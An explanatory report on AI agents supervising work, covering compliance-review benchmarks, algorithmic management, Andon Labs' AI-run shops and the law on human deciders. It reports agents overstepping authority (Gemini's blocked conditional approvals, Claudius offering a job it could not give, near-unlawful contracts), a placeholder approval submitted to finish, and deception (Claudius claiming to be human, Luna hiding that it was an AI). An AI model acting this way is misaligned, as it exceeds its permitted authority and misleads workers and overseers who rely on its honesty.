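Agents look much better at saying no when the rules are written down. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) tested them on the reviews that a large company carries out before it buys, connects or builds software. Each of 300 invented projects went through five or six reviews by departments such as legal, security and procurement. For each review, the agent had to decide whether the project could proceed, list the problems and the actions needed, quote its evidence, and stay within its authority.

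| Reviewer, September 2026 | Reviews correct in every respect | Projects with every review correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.2% | 24.7% |
| Ordinary program applying the rules | 100% | 100% |

The decisions were better than these figures suggest. Gemini made the right decision in every review, and DeepSeek did in 95%. Most failures came from quoting evidence in a form the test did not accept. Serious mistakes were rare, but GPT-5.6 Luna approved a project that lacked a required data-processing agreement, and DeepSeek submitted a placeholder approval when it had to finish.

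The second column is lower because one faulty review spoils a whole project. The models were unreliable even when they repeated the same projects. When Canale ran 15 of the projects three times each, Gemini got every review right in all three runs for nine projects, Luna for three and DeepSeek for none.

The last row of the table is probably the most useful one for a firm. An ordinary program made no mistakes when it had the same explicit rules and tidy list of facts about each project as the agents. A firm that can put its own rules and facts into that form may not need an AI agent to make the decision. Getting the facts is harder. Canale built two versions of a project. The text of the 26 Word documents was the same in both, but a separate data file gave different results for the check on the supplier. A reviewer, human or AI, who read only the Word documents could not have decided both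 cases correctly.

The agents also sometimes tried to exceed their authority. They could approve a project with conditions if the rules allowed it. Gemini tried to do so 864 times, and the software blocked 466 of those attempts. Gemini's clean record on approvals therefore depended partly on the software, and a firm that used the agent without such a block cannot assume it would get the same result.

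Canale also warns against treating success rates as hours saved. Suppose an agent handles 80% of cases and passes the other 20% to a person. If those cases already took twice as long as the average, they accounted for 40% of the original hours. If each now takes the person 50% longer, perhaps because she has to work out what the agent did, they take up 60%. The firm has automated 80% of the cases but saved at most 40% of the hours, and any time spent checking what the agent approved reduces that saving.

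### Managers' paperwork and simulated businesses

Another way to test agents is to have them produce the kinds of documents that managers produce. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including general and operations managers and the first-line supervisors of office workers and of retail sales workers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared an AI's finished work with a person's without knowing which was which. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Both figures are averages across all 44 occupations.

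The tasks in GDPval start with clear instructions and end with a finished file. They test whether an AI can write a plan, but not whether it can keep the plan working when, for example, two people call in sick. The results are therefore relevant to the step at which AI recommends a plan and a manager approves it.

Simulated businesses come closer to testing coordination. TheAgentCompany is an imitation software firm where agents use internal websites and can message simulated colleagues. Some of the tasks are in project management and human resources. In 2025 the best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 30% of the tasks by itself. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in February 2025, an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly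 wrong, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. These models are now old, and developers have since let agents run real shops. Vending-Bench's method is still useful because it can show how a small mistake in the second week ruins the fourth month, which a test on a single document would not reveal.

### Which coordinating tasks agents can do

The table below sorts the tasks by how agents performed in the newest of these tests for each task. Current models may well do better on tasks whose newest test is from 2025.

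| Coordinating task | How agents did | Test and models |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing a smaller model on parts of a programming job | Well | *Delegent*, November 2026: GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Approving or refusing under written rules, with the facts supplied | Well in single reviews, less reliably over a whole project | Canale, September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash and two others |
| Sharing out questions that do not depend on each other | Better than one agent alone | Kim and colleagues, 2025: nine models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
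| Sharing out steps that depend on each other | Worse than one agent alone | Kim and colleagues, 2025: the same models |
| Running a project to its goal, quickly and within the rules | Unreliably | Masters and colleagues, October 2025: GPT-5 |
| Choosing a direction before the results are in | Unreliably, and no better than guessing when the evidence comes late | Pan and colleagues, September 2026: 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol best |
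| Stopping when the data no longer support going on | Badly | *DMAIC-Bench*, October 2026 |
| Coaching staff, settling disputes, getting people to accept their assignments | Not tested in these studies | None |

For the contact-centre leader, reporting and the routine part of scheduling look most like the tasks near the top. Much of scheduling is applying known rules to known facts, which the agent could leave to ordinary software. Exceptions are harder to place. A refund slightly over the limit resembles one of Canale's reviews, while deciding to drop a new call script that is annoying customers is closer to the cases in *DMAIC-Bench*.

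The last row covers a large part of her job, but none of these tests included real employees. The simulated people in MA-Gym could delay a project, but they had no childcare commitments or grievances about last month's rota. A firm could give an agent last month's absences and call volumes in the order they arrived and compare its choices with the leader's. This would show whether the agent would have picked someone to cover a Saturday shift, but not whether that person would have agreed to come in.

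## Where software already supervises people

Few AI agents have managed real employees, but simpler software has done so for more than a decade. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced the term in *Working with Machines* (2015), a study of Uber and Lyft drivers. Most of this software applies fixed rules or makes one narrow prediction, so it falls well short of an AI agent. Its use is still helpful evidence of which roles AI agents might take over first, because firms have already chosen which parts of supervision to give to software.

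### Four workplaces

In ride-hailing, software does nearly all of the supervising. When a passenger requests a trip, the app offers the job to the nearby driver who could get there soonest, usually with a few seconds to accept. It follows the car by GPS and records refusals and cancellations. Passengers rate the driver from one to five stars. Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings and can close the account if the average stays too low for the driver's city. A person usually gets involved late, when a driver appeals or a passenger reports something serious. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in several dismissals of Uber drivers had been hardly more than symbolic. Food-delivery apps work in much the same way.

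In a large warehouse, a handheld scanner shows each picker which shelf to go to and what to take. Each scan is timestamped, so software can calculate how many items someone picks an hour and how long they have gone without scanning. In 2019 Colin Lecher of The Verge reported on a letter in which an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in a little over a year. The company said supervisors could override the system, which would put these dismissals at step 3 of the four-step scale, where a decision takes effect unless a person objects. Supervisors on the floor also deal with injuries, broken equipment and other problems the scanner does not record.

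Contact centres use software to choose who takes the next call and to record how long each call and break lasts. Software can also transcribe and score every call, not just the samples that quality analysts check. The scores go to a team leader, who normally decides what to do about them. Some programs also coach people during the call. In 2019, Kevin Roose described in the New York Times a program at the insurer MetLife that showed a call handler a speedometer when she was talking too fast and a heart when she needed to sound more sympathetic.

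For shift work, software forecasts how many customers will come at each time of day, calculates how many staff are needed, and fits the shifts to people's availability. The manager can usually change the rota before staff see it. Time-clock software records who arrives late, and the manager decides whether to say anything. Apps can also approve shift swaps in the manager's place. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and Kesavan, 2018) describes an experiment at 28 Gap stores in which staff could trade shifts through an app without asking a manager. The package of changes, which also made people's hours more regular, raised median sales by 7%. This suggests that scheduling software could hurt sales if it makes hours less regular by fitting staff as tightly as possible to forecast demand.

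On the four-step scale, the usual arrangement in each workplace is roughly as follows, though firms differ.

| Workplace | Assigning work | Rating people | Disciplining people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing and delivery | Step 4 | Step 4, using customers' scores | Step 3 or 4, with a person hearing appeals |
| Warehouse picking | Step 4 | Step 4 | Step 2 or 3 |
| Contact centre | Step 4 for individual calls | Step 1 or 2 | Step 1 |
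| Shop rota | Step 2 or 3 | Step 1, for lateness only | Step 1 |

Software has taken over the most supervision in ride-hailing and warehouses, where the work produces a digital record and output is easy to count. The tasks are also short. A trip might take twenty minutes and a pick less than one, so a bad assignment does little harm and soon shows up in the data. Finally, the workers are easy to replace, which has nothing to do with how good the software is. A warehouse can tolerate a crude rule for dismissing pickers if a new one learns the job in a few days. The same rule would be expensive for a firm that needed months to replace an engineer, however well it measured the engineer's work.

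Contact centres have the digital records and the short tasks, but it is harder to measure whether a call went well than to count parcels. If a language model can judge from a transcript whether the caller's problem was solved, the rating of call handlers could move to step 3 or 4 without any change in the handlers' work.

### How many firms use it

The broadest figures come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States, summarised in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Managers said whether their firms had software for any of 15 purposes, such as allocating schedules, tracking work speed and setting targets. In the United States, 90% said their firms had software for at least one of these purposes, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

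The definition is very broad. Many of the tools involve no AI, and even an electronic time clock could count, because the definition includes tools that collect data about workers without processing it. But this breadth doesn't fully explain the American figure, since 76% of US managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five, according to the OECD's *AI and work*.

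Workers report less use of such software than managers do. Tech Policy Press' *We need better data on workplace AI* describes a survey by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez in which more than two-thirds of US workers reported some digital monitoring, and nearly 40% said an algorithm assigned their tasks or schedules. The two surveys are compatible, because a firm that uses software to schedule one department counts as a user in the managers' survey even if most of its staff never encounter the tool.

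The managers' answers broadly fit the table of workplaces above. In the European countries, 69% of managers reported tools that instruct workers and 67% tools that monitor them, but only 35% reported tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% of managers had tools for rewarding good performance and 14% for sanctioning poor performance. The OECD suggests that regulation and the attitudes of firms and workers may explain low adoption of the more sensitive tools. If so, the 14% reflects firms' willingness to use software for sanctions more than the software's capabilities.

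Managers who use the tools seem fairly happy with them. About 60% said the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and more autonomy. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic, which leaves them little basis for rejecting its recommendations.

Sixty per cent of the managers also said the tools had made analytical skills more important, and 32% said the same of social skills such as empathy and resolving conflicts.

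### How people respond to a software boss

In some settings, people work better for software than for a person. For *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bai, Dai and colleagues ran a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Half of the pickers got their lists of items from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half got theirs from a person, but the same rule determined both sets of lists. Pickers who used the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and picked about 16% to 18% faster. The main results held in a second group of warehouse workers.

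Schlund and Zitek found nearly the opposite in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024). In two of their four experiments, people came up with ideas while either a person or an AI supposedly monitored them. Those under AI surveillance did worse and criticised the monitoring more. In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Those who imagined AI surveillance felt they had less autonomy and were more inclined to resist it. These effects were weaker when the surveillance was meant to help people improve.

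The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this conflict. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reports an online experiment in which 228 people read about management decisions, four in all, made by either a person or an algorithm. They thought the two were equally fair and trustworthy at assigning work and scheduling, but that the algorithm was less fair and less trustworthy at hiring and evaluating people. The main worry when someone hands out pick lists is favouritism, and a machine has no personal ties to the workers. In evaluating a person's work, the worry is that the evaluator will miss what the numbers leave out.

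The setting may matter as well. The Alibaba pickers were doing their real jobs, while Lee's participants and many of Schlund and Zitek's were imagining a situation. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tested feedback on real work, given to 265 employees of a financial technology company. Feedback produced by an AI raised performance by 12.9% compared with feedback from human managers. Telling employees that the feedback came from an AI lowered performance by 5.4%, with a smaller effect on people who had been at the company longer. If the two effects simply add up, AI feedback still improved performance more than managers' feedback did, even when employees knew its source. The dislike that people report in imagined situations is therefore real, but its effect may be smaller than the benefit of better feedback.

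There is less evidence on quitting. Hertel-Fernandez's survey links more intensive management technology to lower job satisfaction, but employers may use more of it in jobs that were already unpleasant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved 14% more issues an hour, customers asked for a manager less often, and fewer workers left. The assistant did some of a team leader's coaching but had no power to punish anyone, so the study gives little reason to expect the same effect on quitting from software that issues warnings.

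### When the AI leads and calls on people

In most of these cases, software hands a person a complete task. An AI agent could instead run the whole job and ask people to do the parts it cannot. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, built a system that treats a person as one of the agent's tools. Before the work starts, the person fills in a questionnaire about their skills, what they know and which decisions they want to keep. The agent then repeatedly splits the job into smaller parts and decides who should do each one. It calls on the person when a part requires human judgment, action in the physical world, information that only the person has, or the person's permission.

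The test had 32 participants, half planning a trip and half writing a story outline. Each participant did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with this system and one with an ordinary assistant that left them in charge. Both systems used GPT-4o. Travel plans met 86.7% of the requirements when the AI led and 72.7% when the person did. Independent readers also preferred the stories written under the AI's lead. Writing the story took less mental effort when the AI led, but the reduction for travel planning was not statistically significant.

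The results may reflect how many questions the AI asked more than who was in charge. The system that led the work had detailed guidance on drawing out people's preferences, and a human-led assistant with the same guidance might have done as well. The participants were also more like clients than employees, since they decided what kind of trip they wanted and nobody assigned them shifts. Some still felt "carried along" by the AI, which in a workplace could be a sign that real authority had passed to it.

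### AI agents in charge of shops

The best-documented live trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on a shop in Anthropic's office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, run by an agent that Anthropic named Claudius. According to The Decoder, the first phase lasted a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

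For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It also put Claudius under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set weekly targets and had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

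The chief executive, Cash, probably deserves little of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue. It had formal authority over the shop's finances, but it approved about nine in ten of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. This left Claudius with much of the real authority. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Checking work is only useful if the checker notices mistakes the worker missed, and Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

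Two simpler changes helped more. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and put a separate agent with its own tools in charge of custom clothing. People still had to step in when, for example, both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 US law. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, before someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

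Andon Labs has since let agents hire people. Fortune (2026) reports that in the company's businesses, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customer communications and logistics. An agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and interviewed staff by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some applicants work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when applicants asked, on the grounds that doing so would put off good candidates. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits.

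The shop has lost money. Luna's budget had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 by September, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that the rent is $7,500 a month, so a human manager might have lost money there too. Some mistakes were clearly Luna's. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It also failed to schedule anyone for a day of the opening weekend, although it got someone to come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026).

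Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, has had similar trouble. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on setting up. Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish used. On some days it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also messaged staff outside working hours. Business had not picked up by November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

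These costs do not include all the human effort. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its vending business was still small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. Some of the burden also fell on outsiders. Willison (2026) objected that Mona sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY" to undo its mistakes and wasted police time with a poor diagram. Willison argued that a person should check any action that affects outsiders.

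Staff had mixed opinions of their AI boss. One clerk at Andon Market, quoted by IEEE Spectrum, called Luna a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off. He also ignored some of its instructions, such as to check something in the back when that would leave the shop floor empty. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. In Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*, another employee said it was "the easiest job I've ever had", partly because his supervisor was hardly there. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so their livelihoods don't depend entirely on Luna's judgment. Workers whose wages depended on an AI might resent it more and be less willing to ignore its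 instructions.

The trial's clearest test of supervision came in August, when one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but did nothing more. Eventually people at Andon Labs asked it to look up its policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

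Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model might not have forgotten the policy. But a time clock with a simple rule would have flagged the problem within a couple of weeks. Luna was more useful for work a time clock cannot do, such as interviewing applicants or finding someone to cover a shift at short notice. A firm that wanted an AI supervisor would probably do best to use ordinary software to keep the records and an agent to talk to people about them. The firm would still have to choose who makes the final decision about firing someone.

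## Deciding which decisions must stay with a person

When Luna recommended dismissing the employee who kept arriving late, people at Andon Labs made the final decision. Another firm might leave that decision to the software, depending on how much the software's mistakes would cost. In some places, though, the law requires a person to decide, however much the firm would save by using software.

### What a mistake costs

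Suppose a manager's decision takes $6 worth of her time and is wrong 2% of the time, while an AI agent's decision costs $0.20 and is wrong 4% of the time. These figures are invented. If a mistake costs the firm *L* dollars, the average cost of a decision is

manager: 6 + 0.02*L*

AI agent: 0.20 + 0.04*L*

The agent saves $5.80 on each decision but makes two more mistakes in every hundred, so it is cheaper only when *L*, the cost of a mistake, is less than $290 ($5.80 / 0.02).

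If a bad shift swap leaves the shop short of staff for an afternoon and costs it $80, the average cost per request is $7.60 with the manager and $3.40 with the agent, so the firm should use the agent. If a wrongful dismissal costs $40,000 in compensation, legal fees and recruitment, the average cost per decision is $806 with the manager and about $1,600 with the agent.

High stakes are a reason to keep the manager in this role only because her error rate is lower than the agent's. A small change in the difference between the two rates would change the $290 limit greatly.

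| AI agent's error rate | The agent is cheaper while a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|
| 8% | $97 |
| 4% | $290 |
| 3% | $580 |
| 2.5% | $1,160 |
| 2% or lower | any amount |

For decisions where people still make fewer mistakes than AI, cheaper AI would move the limit much less than better AI would. Even if the agent were free, the limit would rise only from $290 to $300.

The calculation leaves out several things a firm would need to know. Few firms measure how often their managers are wrong, and for dismissals they mostly can't, because nobody finds out how the dismissed person would have done had they stayed. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent can make correlated errors, which don't average out as independent ones do. A shop whose manager misreads the holiday rules can borrow staff from the next town, but if an agent misreads them for 500 shops, there is nobody to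 borrow, so each mistake does more harm than it would alone.

The firm also counts only its own losses. Suppose the bad swap costs the shop $80 and an employee $400, because she loses a day's pay and has already paid for childcare. The total is $480, well over the limit, but the firm would still choose the agent unless the law or the threat of losing staff made it count her losses.

### Are middle managers most at risk?

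The same comparison is at the centre of a model by Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, which covers a whole hierarchy. In their model, a firm replaces a person with AI when

*C*′ + *λR*′ < *C* + *λR*.

Here *C* is the cost of having a person do the work, *R* is the risk of relying on that person, such as errors and absence, and *λ* is the weight the firm gives to risk. *C*′ and *R*′ are the same quantities for AI. In the shift-swap example, *R* is the error rate times the cost of a mistake, and *λ* is 1. Banerjee and Singh divide the AI's risk into unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the firm's reputation, with weights that depend on the industry. A hospital might give most weight to legal exposure, and a retailer to reputation.

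The condition is little more than a rule to choose the cheaper option. The model's predictions come from a three-part assumption about how costs grow. The cost of AI rises no faster with capability than pay rises with skill. The training cost per use becomes negligible as more people use the system. The cost of AI rises no faster than the cost of people from one level of the hierarchy to the next.

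Banerjee and Singh derive from this the conditions under which middle managers are the most likely to be replaced. Replacing senior people saves more because they cost more, but it is also less feasible because they carry more responsibility. If feasibility improves quickly enough just below the top, replacement is most likely in the middle.

Their numerical example is a professional services firm with 256 analysts and four levels of managers above them. The cost of people rises by 40% per level and the cost of AI by 8%, before adding risk. They multiply AI's cost advantage at each level by a feasibility score between 0 and 1. The last column below shows the result if the cost of AI doubles at every level, which violates their assumption.

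| Level | AI's yearly cost advantage, after risk | Feasibility | Advantage × feasibility ($ thousands) | The same, if AI's cost doubles per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $173,700 | 0.25 | 43 | 3 |
| Senior managers | $131,600 | 0.55 | 72 | 32 |
| Managers | $103,900 | 1.00 | 104 | 73 |
| Junior managers | $82,300 | 0.80 | 66 | 58 |
| Analysts | $60,600 | 0.50 | 30 | 30 |

Managers rank first in both cases, so the result in this example does not depend on the cost assumption, but it does depend on the feasibility scores, which Banerjee and Singh chose to illustrate the idea. With equal scores at every level and their original costs, the chief executive would rank first. Raising the score for senior managers from 0.55 to 0.80 would be enough to rank them ahead of the managers below them.

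The example also seems to count responsibility twice. The yearly penalty for AI risk already rises from $30,000 for an analyst to $180,000 for the chief executive, to reflect greater legal and reputational exposure. The feasibility scores are also lower for senior roles, for much the same reasons.

The skill part of the assumption has even less to do with managers, because the model includes individual skill only for the workers at the bottom. For those workers, the result comes mainly from the gap between a $70,000 starting salary and a basic AI cost of about $10,000. Even if the cost of AI rose with skill exactly as fast as pay does, an AI analyst would cost about $64,000, including risk, compared with $101,500 for a person.

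AI costs may not behave as assumed. Harder decisions may need a stronger model, longer reasoning and more checking, all of which cost money. The high cost of running the AI at Andon Labs' Stockholm café also suggests that firms can't assume AI will be cheap to run. The condition is still useful for individual decisions, where a firm can estimate the costs and error rates. The claim about middle managers is better treated as a hypothesis, and testing it would require evidence on what makes it feasible to hand over a decision.

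### Who should decide last

Firms often use both a person and an agent, with one checking the other, and then have to choose who goes last. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) proposes putting last whoever has the highest ratio of the chance of correcting an error to the chance of adding one.

To see why, suppose a draft rota is wrong with probability *p*. A checker who corrects a wrong rota with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *n* leaves it wrong with probability

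*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*n*.

Applying this formula twice for each order of checkers A and B shows that putting B last gives fewer errors exactly when *c*/*n* is higher for B than for A. The quality of the original draft doesn't affect which order is better.

Suppose 10% of draft rotas contain an error. An AI checker corrects 80% of the bad ones and spoils 4% of the good ones, so its score, the first rate divided by the second, is 20. The manager corrects only 50% but spoils 1%, so her score is 50. If the AI checks first and the manager last, 3.7% of rotas end up wrong, compared with 4.9% in the opposite order. The manager should go last even though the AI corrects more errors, because nobody is left to correct the errors that the last checker introduces.

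If a better AI spoils only 1% of good rotas, its score rises to 80 and it should go last. The error rate is then 2.1%, compared with 2.4% if the manager still goes last. Hadfield and Koh ask how much efficiency we would give up by insisting that people make final decisions. In this invented case, the loss is about three extra mistakes per thousand rotas, which seems small if there are other reasons to want a person there.

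In Zhong's model, people also work harder in later positions, where they concentrate on not adding errors. Moving the manager earlier might therefore make her less careful.

The rule works best where there is a right answer and the deciders make different kinds of mistakes. A rota either breaks the rules on rest breaks or it doesn't, but a manager and an employee may disagree about what would count as an error in a dismissal. A checker's score also depends on whose work it checks, so an AI like Seymour Cash may score worse when checking an agent with the same weaknesses than when checking a person.

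A firm can also divide cases between the AI and people instead of having both check every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction had almost no benefit alone. They gave it too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

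Dividing the decisions between the agent and the manager could remove the $290 limit. Suppose the agent is unsure about 200 of 1,000 decisions and makes only 10 mistakes in the 800 it is sure about. The manager takes the difficult 200 and also makes 10 mistakes. The total is 20, the same as if she had decided all 1,000 herself, but the cost falls from $6,000 to $1,400, so the firm would prefer this arrangement whatever a mistake costs. It works only if the agent's confidence is a good guide to when it is right, which the firm would have to test on its own decisions.

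### What the law requires in December 2026

Banerjee and Singh treat legal exposure as a cost, which is reasonable for the risk of a fine, but a rule that a person must decide removes the option of letting AI decide. Their model predicts that if AI is cheaper and the law sets a minimum amount of human involvement, the firm will provide exactly that minimum. The wording of the rule therefore matters a lot, and a duty to have a person decide is much stronger than a duty to inform people or let them appeal.

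Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly qualifies, while a single shift swap probably does not. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a specific law permits, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

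Having a manager sign off on an automated decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be the decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a productivity score might count as the decision to dismiss someone if managers nearly always follow it. Britain's rules are now looser, as its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant decisions to be fully automated if the people affected are told about them and can get a person to intervene.

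The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter, but covers only work organised through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm, but software can still assign trips. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers also gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive protects the people who oversee the software from punishment for overriding it.

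Only four member states put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries tagged in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the EU at about 43 million. Without a national law, these workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, though they still have their rights under the GDPR.

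The EU's AI Act also applies to ordinary employers. It classes AI as high-risk when firms use it to recruit people, decide on promotions or dismissals, monitor and evaluate workers, or assign tasks based on personal traits or behaviour. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives about such systems and assign trained people with the necessary authority to oversee them. The overseers must be able to override or stop the system, but the Act does not require them to make each decision. A firm could therefore comply with this part of the Act at step 3, where the software decides and a person can object.

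These duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one relevant standard by October 2026. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could easily cover software that rates how sympathetic a call handler sounds.

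American law generally leaves private employers much freer. Most can dismiss people for any reason except those the law specifically prohibits, such as race or age. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many larger businesses to give notice of automated employment decisions, and often to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. California also requires large warehouses to tell workers their quotas, and bars quotas that would keep them from taking breaks. In October 2025 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

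Company law often requires humans at the top of a firm. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human. Germany requires the same of every member of a stock corporation's management board, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. These rules do not prevent a board from following an AI system's advice. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL would vote on its investments, though VITAL was never legally a director.

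Other types of company may let software make more of the decisions. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that someone could set up an American limited liability company whose operating agreement requires it to follow a piece of software, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers dispute that courts would accept this.

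| Rule | Must a person decide? | Duty to inform or allow appeal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for decisions with serious effects, unless an exception applies | Human intervention and a right to contest under the contract and consent exceptions | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, for restricting, suspending or closing accounts | Information, reasons and human review | Four states met the 2 December deadline |
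| AI Act, employment systems | No, but a person must be able to override the system | Notice to workers and their representatives | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | No | Notice | In force |
| California privacy rules | No | Notice, and often an opt-out or an appeal | Employers must comply from January 2027 |
| Delaware law on directors | Yes, on the board | None | In force |

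These rules would not generally stop an agent from taking over the contact-centre leader's shift-swap approvals and routine reports. In the EU, the leader or someone else with real authority would usually still have to decide on dismissals. Such decisions take managers' time however good AI becomes, which limits how many people one manager can supervise.

### Does accountability need a human decider?

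A firm can compensate people harmed by an AI agent's decisions. So if accountability means compensating the victim, the common objection that software cannot be accountable is a weak reason to keep a human decider. Employers are already liable for most of what their employees do at work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An employee wrongly dismissed by an AI agent could likewise sue the employer.

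It is less clear who should be responsible when an agent makes deals with outsiders. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for all its actions. They note that courts are usually reluctant to hold people liable for things they could not foresee or control, and users may be unable to predict what an agent will do with a broad instruction. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person, with assets that a court could seize. But a firm could then avoid liability by giving its riskiest decisions to an agent that owned almost nothing.

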